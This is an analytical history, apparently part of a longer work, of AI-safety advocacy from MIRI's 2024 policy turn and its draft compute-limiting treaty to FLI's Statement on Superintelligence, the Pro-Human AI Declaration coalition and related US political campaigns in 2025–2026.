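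Twenty years earlier, Yudkowsky had challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help. A limit on training runs comes much closer to meeting that challenge than Hibbard's rule about happiness did, because inspectors can count chips and measure their running time without understanding the program. A ban also would not require officials to recognise a safe AI, which Yudkowsky had always doubted they could do.

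### MIRI's reasons

MIRI (2024) explained its change of course in a *Mission and Strategy Update* by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. MIRI's top priority was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, followed by explaining the danger to a wide audience. Research would probably get less attention than either. If governments were not ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to.

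Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI within nine years. MIRI had also become more hopeful about persuasion. The Time article had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and many people without a technical background had reacted more sensibly than MIRI expected. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. Bourgon still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked worse.

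MIRI could have come to this strategy by losing hope in technical research or by becoming more optimistic about politics. A loss of hope in research could have made a worldwide halt the better option even if the institute thought a halt no more likely to succeed than before. Bourgon reported some of both changes, but the loss of hope in research seems to have mattered more. One commenter who defended the update wrote that without the premise that researchers would fail to solve alignment in time, "I'd indeed be much less gung-ho about government intervention."

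MIRI still had a low opinion of legislatures. In a communications strategy that May, MIRI (2024) predicted that the usual political process would reduce most serious bills to "ineffective compromises", much as Yudkowsky had expected unworkable rules from Congress in 2001. It thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that superhuman AI would otherwise kill everyone, including their own children. It therefore left bargaining and coalition-building to other organisations. Many of their staff, it said, agreed with MIRI in private but watered the message down in public. It also left protests to others, though some of its staff joined them as individuals. MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider respectable, rather than shift it.

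Some of the old attitude to outsiders also survived. MIRI wanted to reach the general public because elected politicians like to please their voters, but it thought only technical audiences could hold it to a high standard. But MIRI no longer wanted to depend on Yudkowsky. It said it was not trying to make him more famous and hoped to find another spokesperson, a considerable change from his remarks about what would happen if a meteorite hit him.

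The biggest change was how much power MIRI was willing to give up. The Singularity Institute had planned to build a superintelligence itself, whereas MIRI was asking governments for a ban that would bind MIRI too. It wanted the ban to last until people understood the technology far better and could keep it away from reckless or malicious users, but it did not make public consent a condition for lifting it. Bourgon has since discussed the future of AI on an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking that raised the question of who should steer a superintelligence even if someone solved alignment. Hibbard would have recognised this question, which MIRI does not answer in its published aims.

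Some of MIRI's sympathisers disliked the change. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where MIRI (2024) posted the same update, one reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage technical research. Another commenter thought at most ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment, too few to justify despair. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed they did not need it, so progress can come suddenly once someone has the right concepts. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, thought its main strength was still research and expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from legislation in the next one to three years. MIRI published her dissent in the update, which a closed organisation would probably not have done.

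### The book and the draft agreement

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. It argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it, and that governments must agree to prevent this. According to *MIRI Newsletter 125*, the book reached the New York Times bestseller list, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a congressional hearing in January 2026.

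The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares warned that they were not policymakers and did not know much about international law. Hibbard had attached a similar warning to his draft regulation in 2003. That November, MIRI's governance researchers published a much fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that the United States and China sign first and other countries join later.

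They concentrated on hardware because chips are easier to watch than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only one company, ASML, builds the machines TSMC needs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main limits, measured in floating-point operations (the elementary calculations a computer performs) and in Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
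|---|---|---|
| Any training | 10²² operations | Developers report their code, data and expected computing, and need approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Any training | 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions |
| Keeping chips in one cluster | The equivalent of 16 H100s, costing about $500,000 | Owners move the chips to a monitored facility |

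The ban would begin at 10²⁴ operations. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than ten times that many. The ban would also affect universities, since 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

The limit on chips helps to enforce the limit on training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the speed at which Hibbard's 2003 rule would have applied to an entire machine. Sixteen of them working at 40 per cent efficiency perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cheat who stayed just below the limit on chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But a hundred such clusters, costing about $50 million, could finish in 18 days if they were linked over the internet and the links did not slow them down. This helps to explain why the draft also restricts research on spreading training across many sites.

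A new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips from the factory to the data centre and check how their owners used them. If it could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, the facility would have to close. Any signatory could request an inspection at short notice, employees could report violations confidentially, and the United States and China would also use their own intelligence agencies. Research that made general AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train, would need supervision or be illegal. Researchers could still work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

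A country accused of cheating would have five days to respond. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. To leave the agreement, a country would have to give a year's notice and let the others make sure it could not go on to build a superintelligence.

The draft also lets signatories use cyberweapons or military force against facilities that are developing superintelligence, in an emergency or once other methods have failed. They would have to publish their reasons, limit the harm to others and stop when the dangerous work stopped. MIRI argues that countries that understood the danger might attack anyway, so it is better to have rules and peaceful alternatives. This is a reasonable argument, but the most important safeguard is weak. The Executive Council would review each attack, but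 it decides by unanimous agreement, so if the United States carried out an unjustified attack, it could presumably block any finding against itself.

MIRI expects the council to consist of the United States and China at first, and "perhaps ultimately". Other countries would have to accept limits they could not vote on. The results of tests on new models would stay secret unless publishing them would reduce the chance of extinction. Two governments can probably agree faster than 190, and these two have most of the advanced AI. Still, the draft gives Hibbard and Hughes only part of what they wanted, because states would control the technology but citizens would not have much control over the agreement.

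It gives MIRI no special authority, however. Governments could veto the Technical Body's decisions, so the experts would advise and inspect but not rule. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that MIRI still thought only its own circle was fit to decide humanity's future.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, then set up secure lines of communication, warn each other of large training runs and test ways of checking compliance. In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo collecting statements since 2017 that, in its view, show China's willingness to discuss global rules for AI. Such statements commit a government to little, so China's response to a proposal for inspections would be better evidence.

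### The Statement on Superintelligence

MIRI had left coalition-building to others, and FLI did most of it. On 22 October 2025 FLI launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Its signatories were asking for a particular policy, unlike those who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023.

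The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000 and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. A later count reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The range of signatories was more unusual than their number. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Hinton, Bengio and Russell alongside Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim also signed, as did the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The singularitarians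 had never had supporters like these, and few of the signatories had any connection with transhumanism.

The signatories meant different things by signing. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Moore called superintelligence immoral and "completely unnecessary". Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he had signed because the risk of everyone dying had to become very low, though not zero, before anyone went ahead. MIRI holds that never building a superintelligence would be tragic.

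People with such different aims can support the same law for years. Their disagreement will matter only if researchers announce that they know how to build a superintelligence safely. MIRI would then presumably want to proceed, while Moore's followers could withhold the public's consent. FLI made consent a separate condition, which gave the public a veto that neither Yudkowsky's *Principles* nor MIRI's strategy had offered. The condition is vague, since nobody has said how large a majority counts as "strong" or who would measure it, but it reflects Hibbard's argument that a safe design is not enough.

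### Unions, churches and the right in New Orleans

In January 2026 about 90 political and community leaders met at a hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else would be there. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reported that FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark had invited them. They included church leaders, trade unionists, conservative academics and Progressive Democrats. FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, had noticed that companies tended to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. In 2017, by contrast, FLI drew up principles for AI at a conference of technology leaders, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed them.

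The result was the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a set of 33 principles that FLI released in March. The signatories wanted to keep humans in charge of AI, prevent it from concentrating power and make executives criminally liable for some serious harms. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. FLI first told reporters that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had signed, then corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The mistake exaggerated labour's support, but the unions that did sign represent many workers.

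The teachers' union joined for its own reasons. Its president, Randi Weingarten, wanted rules for AI in schools and protection for children, and had talked to Tegmark for months. She could not attend the meeting but helped draft the text. She told Nguyen that her union could put only limited pressure on lawmakers alone, but that a group of unions, churches and conservatives might make them nervous. FLI wanted the same allies for its campaign against superintelligence. This was a fairer exchange than the one FLI had offered the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers in 2023.

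Conservatives wanted to protect the family, and some saw the movement's intellectual ancestors as part of the threat to it. In FLI's announcement, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) objects in its preamble to an "influential fringe" that "even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself".

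The complaint about altering humanity applies to MIRI's leaders. According to the 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky and Soares think people should improve human intelligence, for example by copying minds into computers, and leave the alignment problem to the resulting smarter people. They want a halt partly to gain time for this. A conservative who opposes AI because it might replace human beings would hardly accept replacing them by another route. The two sides can cooperate against AI companies, but they want to use the time a halt would give them for opposite purposes.

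That preamble, which FLI was willing to publish, is good evidence that the allies influenced the text. Some of FLI's early supporters came from transhumanist circles and probably would not have chosen those words on their own.

### Children's chatbots and a bill in Florida

Another alliance formed around a bill in Florida. Ron DeSantis, the state's Republican governor, wanted an "AI Bill of Rights" that would stop children from having accounts with chatbot companions without a parent's consent. FLI partnered with Florida's state agencies to address harm to children from such chatbots.

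Humans First, a campaign group that also supported the bill, included people from the New Orleans meeting. Joe Allen, its senior fellow, had attended at Tegmark's invitation and had previously reported on AI for Bannon's programme. Amy Kremer, who ran its work with conservatives, had co-founded Women for Trump. According to Spitfire News, the bill passed the state senate, but the speaker of the house, Daniel Perez, would not allow a vote. Kremer then led a group to his office to demand one.

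The bill's opponents included people who object to age checks and digital identity cards. A company that has to keep children out must check its users' ages, which usually means collecting information from adults too. Civil-liberties groups that distrust AI companies might welcome much of the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* and still oppose this bill, so FLI and Humans First risked losing some allies by keeping others.

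Humans First also held a meeting at a church in New York. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that the audience included engineers from AI companies and neighbours worried about their electricity bills. Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, who helped shape the White House's AI policy, attacked the group online as "a censorship power play". The organisers told the audience that they were nonpartisan, but on social media they featured their pro-Trump members prominently.

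Yudkowsky and Soares also had allies on the left and the right. They promoted their book on Bannon's programme in September 2025, and by March 2026 they had briefed Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator, on superintelligence. Their message did not depend on either party, though a briefing is a much smaller commitment than a jointly written bill.

### Opponents of data centres

Opposition to data centres grew faster than any campaign about extinction. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported an analysis by The Intercept of the two largest networks of political committees that support the AI industry. The networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, but only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The Intercept's reporter thought they had cut back after learning how voters felt about data centres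 and AI. Residents worried mostly about their electricity bills rather than machines escaping human control.

Residents and safety campaigners make natural partners because blocking a data centre prevents models from being trained there. But the two groups agree more about particular data centres than about AI. A company can satisfy the residents by paying for its own power or building somewhere else, and neither would reduce the danger that worries MIRI. Under MIRI's draft, governments would move chips into monitored data centres, so some towns would have to accept data centres.

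Their practical cooperation was also limited. The neighbours' presence at the New York meeting shows contact but not a joint campaign. McCoy (2026), in *The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms*, presented labour struggles and local coalitions as a guide to what opponents of AI should do next. The people in them have their own reasons for fighting the industry, and a campaign against superintelligence would be joining them more than leading them.

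### Dilution, parties and control

MIRI's main objection to coalitions is that each partner will ask for something in return until little of the original demand remains. Suppose a broad coalition has a 20 per cent chance of passing a law that lowers the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, while a blunt campaign has a 2 per cent chance of winning a treaty that lowers it by 40. On average, the coalition lowers the risk by 1 point (0.2 × 5) and the blunt campaign by 0.8 (0.02 × 40). But if anything short of a worldwide halt would leave the risk unchanged, the coalition achieves nothing. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether partial measures would lower the risk, which is more a question about AI than about politics.

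MIRI's own proposals suggest that some partial measures help. Registering chips and warning other countries of large training runs would not stop anything on their own, but governments would need both for an off switch. Coalitions could win these measures without agreeing about the risk of extinction. MIRI can also stay blunt while FLI bargains, as long as the public can tell the two organizations apart.

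A movement tied to one party will lose half the country and may lose everything at the next election. Humans First is the obvious example, but the *Declaration* had supporters on the left and right, including the Progressive Democrats of America, Ralph Nader and Bannon. As a charity, FLI also cannot legally endorse candidates. Sacks's attack shows that Republicans disagree among themselves about AI, so working with Bannon did not mean working for the White House. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reported that critics in the White House and Silicon Valley accused FLI of "doomerism" that would let China get ahead.

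Expert campaigners may also recruit allies for their numbers but keep the decisions for themselves. People worried about AI safety set up Humans in Control, a cross-party group. One risk it listed was that volunteers might campaign for policies that do not reduce the dangers it cares about. It manages this risk with training, "community agreements" and clear core messages. Every campaign needs some discipline, but a volunteer who joins because of job losses might reasonably ask who chose the messages.

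*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* recommended jobs at child-safety organisations such as Fairplay to people interested in AI safety, as a way to gain experience and connections. Someone who took such a job would be doing useful work for children. But colleagues might feel used if they learned that the newcomer's real concern was human extinction, so it would be better to tell them at the start.

Money makes the problem worse, because helping to draft principles gives a union no control over a budget like FLI's. FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, about as much as MIRI (2025) expected to spend in total in 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously before advocates turned their attention to social-media creators and their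 audiences.

The New Orleans meeting is the best reply to this objection. Participants wrote the principles together at several workshops, and at least 94 per cent of the 90 people present approved each one. The organisers had chosen those 90, so this shows agreement among people FLI thought worth inviting, not among unions or churches in general. But the unions had their own members, money and lawyers and could leave whenever they liked, so they were much harder to use than a volunteer would be.

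Some of the new organisations still resemble the old expert networks. FLI's Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose more than 50 member organisations work in "technology, philanthropy, advocacy, policy, and research". The list does not include unions or churches. One of the coalition's projects develops messages that have been shown to move people "from concern to action". This is ordinary campaigning, but it treats the public mainly as an audience.

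### How much common ground there is

FLI's polls suggest that most Americans agree with its main demands. In the poll it released with the Statement, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the existing lack of rules. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure seems to include everyone who did not choose the status quo, even people with no firm opinion.

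In another FLI poll, from February 2026, 69 per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was a scientific consensus on safety, and 9 per cent disagreed. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that 73 per cent supported protecting children and families from AI designed to make them emotionally dependent, while 15 per cent preferred to let AI act as a tutor or companion without strict limits. These questions contrasted human control and accountability with speed and minimal regulation. Support might have been lower if they had mentioned slower medical research or a Chinese lead as possible consequences of restrictions.

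Public agreement about superintelligence also did not make it a priority for voters. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing experts who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. Voters in 2026 did not rank AI itself high among the issues that decided their votes. A politician who agreed with 69 per cent of the public about superintelligence could therefore do nothing about it and lose very few votes.

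Proposals in Congress addressed several of these worries separately. Sherman wrote about legislation on AI after taking up the extinction argument, while progressives in the House introduced a resolution in October 2026 against bailing out AI companies if their investments collapsed. Conservatives who dislike bailouts and trade unionists who dislike billionaires could both support that resolution, but it would not slow any training runs. Two days after the midterm elections, Kleinman (2026), in *Statement*, declared on FLI's behalf that "the pro-human movement is winning". The movement had found more allies than the singularitarians ever had, but most of them had joined for reasons other than banning superintelligence.
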